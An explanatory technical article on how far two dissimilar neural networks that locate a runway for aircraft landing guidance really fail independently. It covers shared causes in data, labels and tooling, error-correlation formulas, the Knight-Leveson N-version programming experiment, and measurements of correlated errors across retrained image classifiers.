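
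### Two networks that locate a runway

Suppose an aircraft has two channels for landing guidance. In each channel, a camera feeds a neural network that marks the four corners of the runway. The channel then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners and the runway's known dimensions. A comparator withholds guidance when the two positions differ too much. A wrong position close to the ground with no warning would be catastrophic. EASA would not yet accept two models as the only safeguard against this, but the example is convenient because researchers have documented the data in detail.

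The data come from LARD, a public collection of runway images from Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and their partners. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presented the first version. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which contains about 110,000 synthetic images from five generators: Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator.

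In the example, model A learns from the Google Earth Studio images and model B from the Flight Simulator images. The models also have different topologies, starting weights, training frameworks, processors and cameras. The top of the error tree looks like this:

- Wrong position near the ground with no warning (OR)
  - Both channels give similar wrong positions (AND)
    - Channel A is wrong because of its camera, its network or the computer that runs it
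    - Channel B is wrong because of its camera, its network or the computer that runs it
  - The navigation database supplies wrong runway dimensions to both channels
  - One channel is wrong and the comparator fails to block the output

The navigation database can cause the condition alone, so it is a single-member set, and differences between the networks do not protect against it. The network branches need the most expansion, following the order of the development chain.

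### Operating conditions, images and labels

Engineers first define the operational design domain. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) explains that a poor description of the operating environment leads to a poor definition of the model's domain, which affects data collection and then performance.

The first LARD domain, for example, allowed the aircraft's nose to point no more than 10 degrees to either side of the runway direction. A pilot approaching at 140 knots in a 36-knot crosswind has to point the nose about 15 degrees into the wind. The second version allows 18.5 degrees close to the runway and 24 degrees farther out. The first version also covered only airports with one runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues.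 Two models built to the old definition could both misplace the runway in a strong crosswind, or both choose the wrong one of two parallel runways. Separate teams would be less likely to leave the same gap if they defined the domain from different operating records. To remove the shared cause, one channel would have to find the aircraft's position in another way, for example by satellite navigation.

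The next shared cause is the source of the images. A generator may draw paint, asphalt or shadows in a way that occurs nowhere else, and a model may learn to rely on this. Using two generators protects against a peculiarity of one, provided that they really differ. Bougacha and colleagues found that models trained on ArcGIS and on Bing Maps behaved similarly. They had expected this because both sources lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain. A simulator that builds the runway as a three-dimensional object differs more from either source.

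Changing the generator leaves the scenes the same. All the LARD generators use the same scenario format, and each scenario file fixes the aircraft's positions, the camera's field of view, the date and the time. If both models' images come from one file and every entry is set in mid-morning, neither model's images will show a low sun.

The rules for rejecting images can also leave the same gap in both models' training data. With 30 pictures of each runway from each of five generators, close to 980 runways would have given nearly 150,000 images, but roughly a quarter are missing from the final set. Among other things, the developers discarded images in which the generator had badly degraded or omitted the runway markings. That is sensible for a rendering fault, but real paint also wears away, so two models trained on the remaining images may both fail on a worn runway. Separate scenarios and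 rejection rules for each model would remove these common sources of error.

Labelling rules are harder to separate. On some runways, aircraft must touch down at a displaced threshold, which is past the start of the pavement, often so that they clear obstacles on the approach. If the labelling rule puts the runway corners at the start of the pavement, 300 metres too early, both models place the runway 300 metres too close. On a 3-degree descent, the aircraft then flies 300 × tan 3°, or about 16 metres, too low all the way down. The comparator accepts the two positions because they match.

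*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the DEEL research programme, gives a similar example from road traffic. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. If two labelling teams both follow that definition, hiring the second team does not fix the omission. For runways, a second team could write its own labelling rule, and the developers could check both sets of labels against surveyed coordinates.

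Both models also share a form of label, the runway's four corners. Ducoffe and colleagues chose the corners because people can mark them on any picture without knowing the camera's details, but they acknowledge that this representation becomes unstable when something hides part of the runway. If model B learned to mark the runway's centreline and edges instead, the two models would no longer share that weakness.

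The people or tools that apply the rule can also make mistakes. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners and found errors in it, usually of a few metres. In LARD 2.0 images, which are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, one pixel near the centre spans about 6.8 metres at a distance of 6,000 metres but only 0.3 metres at 280 metres. A corner misplaced sideways by three metres is therefore less than half a pixel off at the start of the approach and more than nine pixels off at the end.

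To correct the coordinates, they marked the threshold stripes by hand in 500 overhead images and trained a YOLOv11 object detector on them. They then calculated the corners of the other runways from the detector's output, with a separate set of coordinates for each generator. So a trained model helped make the labels that other models learn from. If the hand-drawn marks were consistently too wide, the same offset could enter the labels of models A and B even though the two models share no images. LARD's test labels would carry the same offset. Using surveyed coordinates for one of the models would remove this shared cause.

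### Training tools, processors and cameras

Developers often start training from the weights of a model already trained for another task. If both networks start from the same public weights, both may keep the same weakness, such as a poor response to small, distant shapes. Starting one of them from random weights removes this source of shared weakness.

Many developers also alter copies of the training images to add variety (augmentation). Two models might share a routine that imitates glare by brightening the whole picture evenly. Real glare wipes out only part of a picture, so neither model would learn to cope with it. Separate teams writing their own routines are less likely to make the same mistake, although both may leave out the same effect.

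The loss function determines which errors training corrects most strongly. If it adds up corner errors in pixels, close-up images dominate, because an error of one metre covers more pixels in them. Two models trained with this loss could both be poor at long range. Measuring one model's errors in metres would remove that common bias.

A fault in the training framework, the software library that runs the training, can affect models with different topologies. Bougacha and colleagues, for example, trained both YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 detectors with the Ultralytics framework. If a developer used one of each, a resizing routine that shifted every image by half a pixel relative to its labels would affect both. The two would also share the framework's default augmentation settings unless the developer changed them. Training one of the models with a second framework keeps a fault in the first from affecting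 both, unless the fault is in a mathematical library that both frameworks call.

After training, a conversion tool rewrites the model for the aircraft's processor. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, treats this step as a source of additional risk because the converted model must still meet its performance guarantees. The report's development process verifies the model after training and again on the aircraft's hardware.

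The tool may also compress the model by pruning parts that contribute little or by storing numbers with fewer bits. Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so the tool has to choose the range they cover, often from a sample of images. If the sample has no images with a low sun, bright scenes may produce numbers above that range, and the compressed model will replace them with the maximum value. Two networks compressed with the same sample could lose the same detail. Using separate tools and separate samples would remove this shared cause.

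A design error in a processor could make every chip of that type calculate wrongly. The Certification Management Team excludes simple parts such as resistors from the assessment and counts processors among the parts most likely to contain design errors. Using chips with separately developed designs removes this common cause.

The cameras can share a wrong lens calibration, which would shift or stretch the runway in both images. Two camera types with separate calibration procedures protect against that, but low sun can still dazzle both. An infrared camera in one channel would reduce the remaining shared risk but would have its own weaknesses.

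### The differences in the DEEL white paper

Delseny and colleagues had already proposed a shorter list of ways to make machine-learning components dissimilar:

| What differs | How it differs | What the difference protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Training data set | Each component learns from its own data set | Corrupted training data, noise |
| Model | Different kinds, such as a decision tree and a neural network | Weaknesses specific to one kind |
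| Implementation | Different software frameworks | Faults in a framework |
| Inputs | Different chains of sensors | Local weaknesses of a component |
| Hardware | Separate hardware components | Hardware failures |

The list pairs each difference with a problem, as the authorities would later require, but some rows are too coarse to rule out shared errors. Models A and B satisfy the first row because they learn from separate images, yet an error in the labelling rule would affect both. Two chips of the same type satisfy the last row, but a design error in that type would affect both.

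The list has no rows for shared requirements or shared labels, although elsewhere the white paper treats the data set as part of the specification. It also has no rows for hyperparameters or initialisation. The white paper's own account of learning errors gives a reason to consider both. It divides the distance between a trained model and the ideal function into three parts:

- **Approximation error** arises because the chosen kind of model cannot represent the ideal function exactly.
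- **Estimation error** arises because the training data are only a sample of possible inputs.
- **Optimisation error** arises because training may stop before it reaches the best weights for those data.

Different topologies can change the approximation error, and different data sets can change the estimation error. Initialisation and some hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, affect where training stops, so they can change the optimisation error. But all three errors measure distance from the ideal function, which the developers can only describe through labels. None of these differences therefore protects against a wrong labelling rule that both models share.

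Delseny and colleagues point out that developers generally use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well, which makes it hard to find a second solution of a different kind. Their open challenge 2.2.2 is whether designers can rely on several dissimilar machine-learning systems, and how to assess the dissimilarity. They did not present their list as a solution. Designers can use it to choose differences, but not to judge how much protection those differences give.

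### The table for the runway example

The table below applies the analysis to models A and B. "Removed" means that a single error of that kind can no longer affect both models. The models can still fail together, because an image can be difficult enough that both get it wrong for unrelated reasons. An error tree does not show such coincidences.

Most of the differences in this design are in software and hardware, while most of the remaining shared causes of error are in the requirements and the data. These shared causes are also the most dangerous for a system that relies on comparison, because a wrong label or runway dimension tends to move both positions in the same direction. Some would be easy to address, since the developers could give model B its own loss function and scenario file without changing the equipment on the aircraft.

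The table applies to only one version of each model. The Certification Management Team expects applicants to update the assessment when the design changes, and retraining a model should count as such a change. If the developers improved model A by adding model B's Flight Simulator images to its training set, the table's entry for the image generator would change from "reduced" to "untouched", even though the system's architecture stayed the same.

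| Result | Possible shared cause | Difference between models A and B | Errors they can still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Starting weights | Public pretrained weights for A, random weights for B | None from this cause |
| Removed | Conversion and compression | Separate tools and sample images | None from this cause |
| Removed | Processor | Separately developed chip designs | None from this cause |
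| Reduced | Image generator | Google Earth Studio for A, Flight Simulator for B | Features that both draw unrealistically |
| Reduced | Augmentation | Separately written routines | Effects that both teams left out |
| Reduced | Training framework | Different frameworks | Faults in a common mathematical library |
| Reduced | Camera | Different types, separate calibration | Glare and other limits of visible light |
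| Reduced, by an unknown amount | Topology, hyperparameters and initialisation | All different | Unknown without measurement |
| Untouched | Operational design domain | None | Missing conditions, such as a strong crosswind |
| Untouched | Scenario file and image rejection | None | Missing sun angles, worn markings |
| Untouched | Labelling rule | None | Runway start in the wrong place |
| Untouched | Corner coordinates | None in the correction procedure | Consistent offsets in the labels |
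| Untouched | Loss function | None | Low accuracy at long range |
| Untouched | Navigation database | None | Wrong runway dimensions |

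## Calculating what a second channel adds

Engineers need to know the joint failure rate, which is the share of inputs on which both channels are wrong, and a list of shared causes does not provide it. They can calculate it by multiplying the two channels' failure rates only if the channels' errors are uncorrelated. In that case, if each channel fails on one input in 1,000, the joint failure rate is 0.001 × 0.001, or one input in a million.

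### The correction for correlated errors

Suppose both channels have the same failure rate *p*. If their failures are independent, the joint failure rate is *p*². If they always fail on the same inputs, it is *p*, and the second channel adds nothing. The error correlation *r* measures where a pair lies between these two cases:

*r* = (joint failure rate − *p*²) / (*p* − *p*²)

Independent failures give *r* = 0 and identical failures give *r* = 1. Rearranging the definition gives the corrected formula:

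joint failure rate = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.1, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is 0.0000999. The joint failure rate is about one input in 10,000, which is about a hundred times the product of the two channels' failure rates. Nearly all of it comes from the correlation. The table shows other values of *r* for the same two channels.

| Error correlation *r* | Joint failure rate | Multiple of the simple product | Improvement over one channel |
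|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 909,000 | 1.1 | 909 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 101 | 10 times |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | None |

A correlation of 0.1 matters a great deal here, though it would count as weak in many fields, because the joint failure rate is roughly 1 + *r*/*p* times the product of the two channels' failure rates, and *p* is small. When *r* equals *p*, the product is about half the true rate. The product is within 10 per cent of the true rate only when *r* is about a tenth of *p* or less.

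Correlation also limits the improvement from adding a second channel to a factor of at most 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.1, the improvement is at most tenfold, however good both channels are. If developers improve both channels from one failure in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and *r* stays at 0.1, the joint failure rate falls only to one in 100,000, while the simple product falls to one in 100 million.

If the two channels have different failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes:

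joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When two channels have different failure rates, the largest possible correlation *r* between their failures is less than 1. Suppose one channel fails on one input in 1,000 and the other on one in 100. If the weaker channel fails on every input that defeats the better one, it adds no protection, yet *r* is only 0.31. A correlation therefore means little unless the developers also state both failure rates.

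### Why separate development does not give independence

The NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs should be expected to fail together even if their developers never communicate, because inputs that are hard for one developer tend to be hard for the others.

Their model starts from all the programs that developers might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input *x*, written *θ*(*x*), is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Two separate developments are two random draws from this population. On any particular input, the draws are independent, so the probability that both programs fail is *θ*(*x*)². The joint failure rate is the average of this square over all the inputs that occur in service. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

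joint failure rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The mean difficulty is the failure rate of an average program, so the first term is the simple product. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. A high failure rate does not by itself make failures dependent. If each input caused 30 per cent of programs to fail, failures would still be independent.

Suppose 99 per cent of inputs each have a difficulty of 0.0001 and the remaining 1 per cent, perhaps images with a low sun, have a difficulty of 0.1.

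- The mean difficulty is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001099, or about one failure in 900 inputs.
- The simple product is 0.001099², or about 1.2 in a million.
- The joint failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 100 in a million.

The joint failure rate is about 83 times the product of the two programs' failure rates, which corresponds to *r* = 0.09. When the first program fails, there is a 91 per cent chance that the image is a hard one, and the second program fails on one in ten hard images. Hard images account for almost all the joint failures. If the operational design domain excluded them, the joint failure rate would fall to one in 100 million.

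Nobody knows the difficulty of every input, but developers can measure each channel's failure rate separately at night, in fog and in low sun, multiply the two rates within each condition, and average the products according to how often each condition occurs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this field, suggests that a regulator could use the result as a limit on what an applicant may claim. The true joint failure rate is probably higher, because some foggy images are harder than others.

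Eckhardt and Lee also calculated what happens when more versions vote. They had no data on the real distribution of difficulty, so they assumed one in which about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest cause 10 per cent of programs to fail. A single version then fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Bringing a majority vote below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. Where more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail. If 60 per cent of programs fail on it, a majority vote of three versions fails 65 per cent of the time.

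Drawing a program at random from a population is a rather abstract idea when people write the programs, but it describes training quite well. Each training run with a new random initialisation is a draw from the models that one procedure can produce. Developers can easily repeat the draw many times, so they could estimate how difficult an image is by counting how many of the resulting models get it wrong.

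The model gives an average over possible pairs, and a particular pair can be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with four imaginary programs and five possible inputs. A random pair from this population fails together on 0.37 per cent of inputs. But two of the four programs fail on exactly the same inputs, 0.85 per cent of the total, so pairing them achieves nothing. Another two never fail together. Developers therefore have to assess the pair they intend to install, even if they know how well the method works on average.

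### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that developers produce by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, *θ*₁(*x*) and *θ*₂(*x*), and the variance becomes a covariance:

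joint failure rate = mean of *θ*₁ × mean of *θ*₂ + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two channels then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose low sun is hard only for the first method, and the second method's hard inputs are a different 1 per cent, those with snow on the ground. Each method still fails on about one input in 900. The joint failure rate is now 0.2 in a million, which is nearly 500 times lower than when low sun was hard for both and about six times lower than the simple product of the two failure rates.

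This advantage is fragile. If one input in 1,000 also comes from a class that defeats each method 10 per cent of the time, such as runways with worn markings, the joint failure rate rises nearly fiftyfold, to 10 in a million. That is seven times the rate expected if the methods failed independently. Developers who make two models different in the ways they thought of can lose most of the benefit to a small class of inputs they overlooked.

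Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, but they think some difference between the methods is always likely. The Eckhardt–Lee result is then the pessimistic extreme for methods that are equally good on average. If the second method is much less reliable, the pair can be worse than using the better method twice, even when the two methods are very different. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that the case for different methods is clearest where one correct channel is enough. When two out of three channels must agree, different methods can make the system less reliable.

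Testing can also change how alike two versions are. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. The same could happen if developers retrain two models until both pass one set of test images. The remaining errors would then be concentrated in cases the test set omits.

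### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students write the same program separately, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and the researchers answered questions by email.

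Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the correct outputs. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student so that they would not remove the same faults from every version. The researchers ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run several million tests. A version failed a test if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

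The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

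The benefit of adding a second version varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from California, failed on all of those 323 inputs and on 613 others, so adding it to version 8 would have prevented no failures. By contrast, versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

Some joint failures came from a shared misconception. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, studied the same 27 programs in more detail. Many of the faults behind the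 joint failures looked unrelated and sometimes lay in entirely different parts of the programs, but the same unusual inputs triggered them.

The second version was still worth having in most cases. Across all possible groups of three voting versions, the average failure rate would have been 0.00004, about 17 times lower than for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

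### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of multi-version programming objected strongly, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote these objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The main objection was that the students had worked casually and a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis and Lyu pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight control software in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this experiment had not tested independence, because it counted only identical faults. Protection depends on whether the programs fail on the same inputs,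 and different faults can also cause that. They added that their students' programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow real diversity, since its specification had six pages and theirs had 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less freedom to differ. Another complaint was that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied that these tests served only to admit programs to the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that cause joint failures.

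Joseph raised the more substantial point that a voting system gives a wrong output only if the wrong versions agree, whereas the experiment counted every case in which a majority was wrong. Knight and Leveson reran the vote on each output value separately and got the same results. The distinction still matters for aircraft, because if two channels are wrong in different ways, a comparator can block the output and the system loses only availability. If they are wrong in the same way, the comparator passes the wrong output and the system loses integrity. The joint failure rate includes both cases, so it is an upper limit on how often matching errors get through.

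The strongest evidence against the critics came from a NASA experiment at four universities, in which Kelly himself took part. The experiment produced 20 programs using a development method close to the one UCLA favoured. The researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs and again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). In a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still described fault correlation as a "debatable topic".

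The objections are reasons the size of the correlation might differ in another project, and Knight and Leveson agreed that their result applied only to their own program. They concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of multi-version programming by assuming independence, not that the method fails. Ashmore and colleagues note a remaining weakness, that students wrote the programs without the rigorous process that aircraft software requires. They also describe an experiment with professional programmers on a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines, in which a second version took over when a check rejected the first version's output. This dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, a roughly fourfold improvement.

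### Millions of programs from a competition website

Twenty or thirty programs are too few to show how the benefit changes with the quality of the versions. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, used more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems, which people around the world submitted to a programming competition website. A test system compiled the programs and usually ran each on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs.

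Unreliable programs failed almost independently. For reliable programs, a second version reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average. These results are compatible, because if two programs each fail on one input in ten, the second can reduce undetected failures only tenfold even if they fail independently. If each fails on one input in 10,000, independence would give a 10,000-fold reduction, far more than 100-fold. With a 100-fold reduction, the formula gives two such programs an *r* of about 0.01.

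Choosing different programming languages for the two versions helped a little more. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) applied the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models to 36,123 programs written for a single problem. According to Ashmore and colleagues, their earlier work had found that programmers were more likely to get a certain kind of loop wrong in C than in Pascal. Language is one of the few differences between versions that researchers have linked to particular mistakes.

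These programs are small, and hobbyists wrote many of them, so the factor of 100 can't be used to predict what two trained models would achieve. More data may come from programs written by language models. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that these models have made programs so easy to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. However, if the same language model writes all the versions, it is a shared cause of error.

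### From images to flight hours

These rates are per input, but aircraft safety requirements are per flight hour. Knight and Leveson could convert to an hourly rate fairly easily because each of their tests represented a separate unusual event. They assumed one such event every ten minutes, which made a million tests equivalent to about twenty years of use. The conversion is harder for consecutive camera images, because each shows nearly the same scene as the one before.

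Suppose two channels each process ten images per second, or 36,000 per hour, and both are wrong on one image in 10,000. Simple multiplication gives 3.6 joint failures per hour. But if the cause is low sun that dazzles both models for a minute at a time, each episode contains 600 wrong images. The same 3.6 wrong images per hour then amount to one episode every 167 hours:

episodes per hour = images per hour × joint failure rate / average number of images per episode

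Counting every image as a separate failure thus overstates how often the aircraft meets a problem and hides how long each problem lasts. Developers might try to suppress isolated errors by requiring five successive images to give consistent positions. If images failed independently, the chance of five joint failures in a row would be 0.0001⁵, and such failures would mislead the system less than once in a trillion hours. In low sun, however, the models can be wrong in the same way for 600 images, so the requirement removes none of these episodes and the rate is still one every 167 hours.

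Littlewood and colleagues describe two ways to analyse a system that runs continuously. The first is to follow every processing step, which requires knowing how strongly a failure at one step predicts a failure at the next. They see no simple way to estimate this, and estimating it is harder if each channel's output also depends on earlier inputs, as it does with a filter that smooths the aircraft's position. The second, practical way is to treat a long period, such as a whole flight, as a single input.

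For landing guidance, the natural unit for measuring failures is one approach. If both channels mislead the aircraft on one approach in a million, and the average flight lasts two hours and includes one approach, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, several hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The unit also affects how much evidence a test provides. A three-minute approach contains 1,800 images, so a million test images may represent only about 556 approaches. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and here each trial would have to be a separate approach.

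The correlation between two channels can also depend on whether failures are counted per image or per approach. Suppose one model fails during the first minute of an approach and the other during the last. They never fail on the same image, so their joint failure rate per image is zero. But if the system disconnects a channel after a long error, the second failure leaves the aircraft without guidance on that approach. Developers could instead measure the failure rates in each operating condition and model how the aircraft moves between conditions. Littlewood and colleagues found that this usually takes as much effort as measuring the reliability of the complete system directly.

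## Varying initialisation, hyperparameters and topology

Nobody can tell from the design alone how many shared errors two models avoid by having different starting weights, hyperparameters or topologies. These differences are the easiest to introduce because they need no new images, labels or sensors. Researchers have measured the effect of each, mostly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. These classifiers are wrong far more often than a flight function could tolerate, so the useful result for aviation is the correlation *r* between two classifiers' errors, which limits the benefit of a second channel to a factor of 1/*r*.

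### Initialisation

Retraining a network from different random initial weights takes one more training run and almost no engineering. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the weights. Training moves downhill from the starting point and ends in a basin. The landscape has many basins of nearly equal depth, and the starting point largely determines which one training reaches.

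Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights but leaves every output unchanged. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore poor evidence of dissimilarity, and engineers have to compare outputs.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the weights and predictions of networks trained from different starting weights. They used three sizes of network, which reached accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The weights of separately started networks were almost as unrelated as two random lists of numbers. Their predictions differed much more than those of snapshots from a single training run.

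The differences were still smaller than uncorrelated errors would produce. If two networks are each right on 90 per cent of images and their errors are uncorrelated, they should give different answers on about 18.9 per cent of images. Only one is right on 18 per cent, and both are wrong in different ways on the other 0.9 per cent. Fort and colleagues calculated this upper limit for their own networks, and the separately initialised ones did not reach it.

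Errors stay similar across training runs because every run fits the same labels, and an image that looks unlike the rest of its class is difficult from any initialisation. Similarly, in Eckhardt and Lee's model, some inputs are more likely than others to cause failures across independently developed versions. A new initialisation mainly changes the result on borderline images.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) used a harder task, ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared many networks with one base network, a ResNet-50. The base network and a copy trained from new starting weights were each wrong on about 23.8 per cent of images. Exactly one of the two was right on 8.5 per cent. Both were therefore wrong on about 19.6 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent if their errors had been uncorrelated. The error correlation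 is 0.77, which limits the benefit of a second network to a factor of 1.3.

Two such networks may differ more than ordinary test images show. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite work by D'Amour and colleagues on **underspecification**, where the training data and the loss do not determine a single model. Models that perform equally well on test images from the same source as the training data can behave very differently in service.

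Fort and colleagues saw something similar when they showed house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. None of the ten classes fits a house number, so disagreement between the networks is a useful warning. The average distance between the networks' output probabilities was 0.384 for separately initialised networks and 0.153 within a single run. A second initialisation may therefore help a comparator notice unfamiliar inputs, but this average does not show how often both networks choose the same wrong class.

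The random seed of a training program usually sets both the starting weights and the order of the training images. Fort and colleagues varied the two separately and found that both changed the predictions, but the starting weights changed them more. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, found no effect from changing the image order for small networks that read handwritten digits. Fort and colleagues also found that, on graphics processors, even the same starting weights and image order did not reproduce a network's predictions exactly. A developer who needs an exact copy of a model should therefore store its weights rather than rely on the seed.

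The two training runs also have to separate early. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier research which found that runs branching from the same partly trained network after a certain point early in training end in connected regions of low loss, even if they see the images in different orders. Two models that start from the same public pretrained weights may already be past that point, in which case a new seed would change little.

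An engineer may count a new initialisation as protection against one unlucky training run, but not as evidence that two channels are dissimilar, because the measured correlations are too high.

### Hyperparameters

Changing hyperparameters takes more effort because developers have to find a second group of settings that gives an accurate model. They often have candidates already, since they normally try many settings before choosing one.

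Hyperparameters affect which basin training reaches and how closely the network fits the training images. A large learning rate can carry the weights out of a narrow basin. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so that it relies less on any one of them. Label smoothing trains the network to assign less than full probability to the labelled class. Networks that differ only in these settings still train on the same images and labels.

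Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues collected 51 variants of this kind and used those with accuracies between 74 and 78 per cent in their main analysis. The following table shows some of the networks they paired with the base network. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates and the share of images that exactly one network classified correctly, with the base network's error rate taken as 23.8 per cent.

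| Second network | Main difference | Its error rate | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Initialisation | 23.8% | 8.5% | 19.6% | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50, learning rate 1.0, very low weight decay | Hyperparameters | 24.3% | 10.1% | 19.0% | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, dropout 0.7 | Hyperparameters | 25.5% | 10.6% | 19.4% | 0.72 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Topology | 22.7% | 10.3% | 18.1% | 0.71 |
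| Inception-V3 (TensorFlow version) | Topology | 22.1% | 12.6% | 16.7% | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16 | Topology | 25.5% | 14.7% | 17.3% | 0.60 |

Moderate changes to the learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect on how often exactly one network was wrong. This happened on 8.50 per cent of images after retraining with the original settings, 8.56 per cent with a learning rate of 0.05 and a weight decay of 0.0002, and 8.64 per cent with 0.2 and 0.00005. Only one copy was retrained with the original settings, so the natural variation between restarts is unknown, and differences this small may be chance.

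Stronger changes made the networks disagree more often, but mostly because the second network became less accurate. With heavy dropout, the share of images on which exactly one network was wrong rose from 8.5 to 10.6 per cent, while the share on which both were wrong fell only from 19.6 to 19.4 per cent. A comparator would block more outputs but catch hardly any more of the base network's errors. More extreme settings reduced accuracy further, to only 69.9 per cent with a learning rate of 0.01, for example.

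Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found the same tendency in a random search on CIFAR-10. They trained 320 networks of the ResNet-110 type, varying the optimiser, the changes made to training images and some details of the topology, and saved ten snapshots of each. The best network classified 96.6 per cent of images correctly. Among the 1,235 snapshots with at least 50 per cent accuracy, pairs were right and wrong on the same images far more often than chance would explain.

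Using different hyperparameters can protect against a bad setting, such as a learning rate that made one training run stop too early. These experiments do not justify claiming that different hyperparameters protect against shared errors in general any better than a new initialisation does.

### Topology

Using a second topology takes more work, because developers have to tune it, convert it for the aircraft's processor and verify it separately, but it changes which functions the network can easily represent. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it builds its answer from local patterns. A vision transformer, such as ViT-B/16 in the table, divides the image into patches and can relate distant patches to each other as early as the first layer. Trained on the same images, the two may learn to rely on different features.

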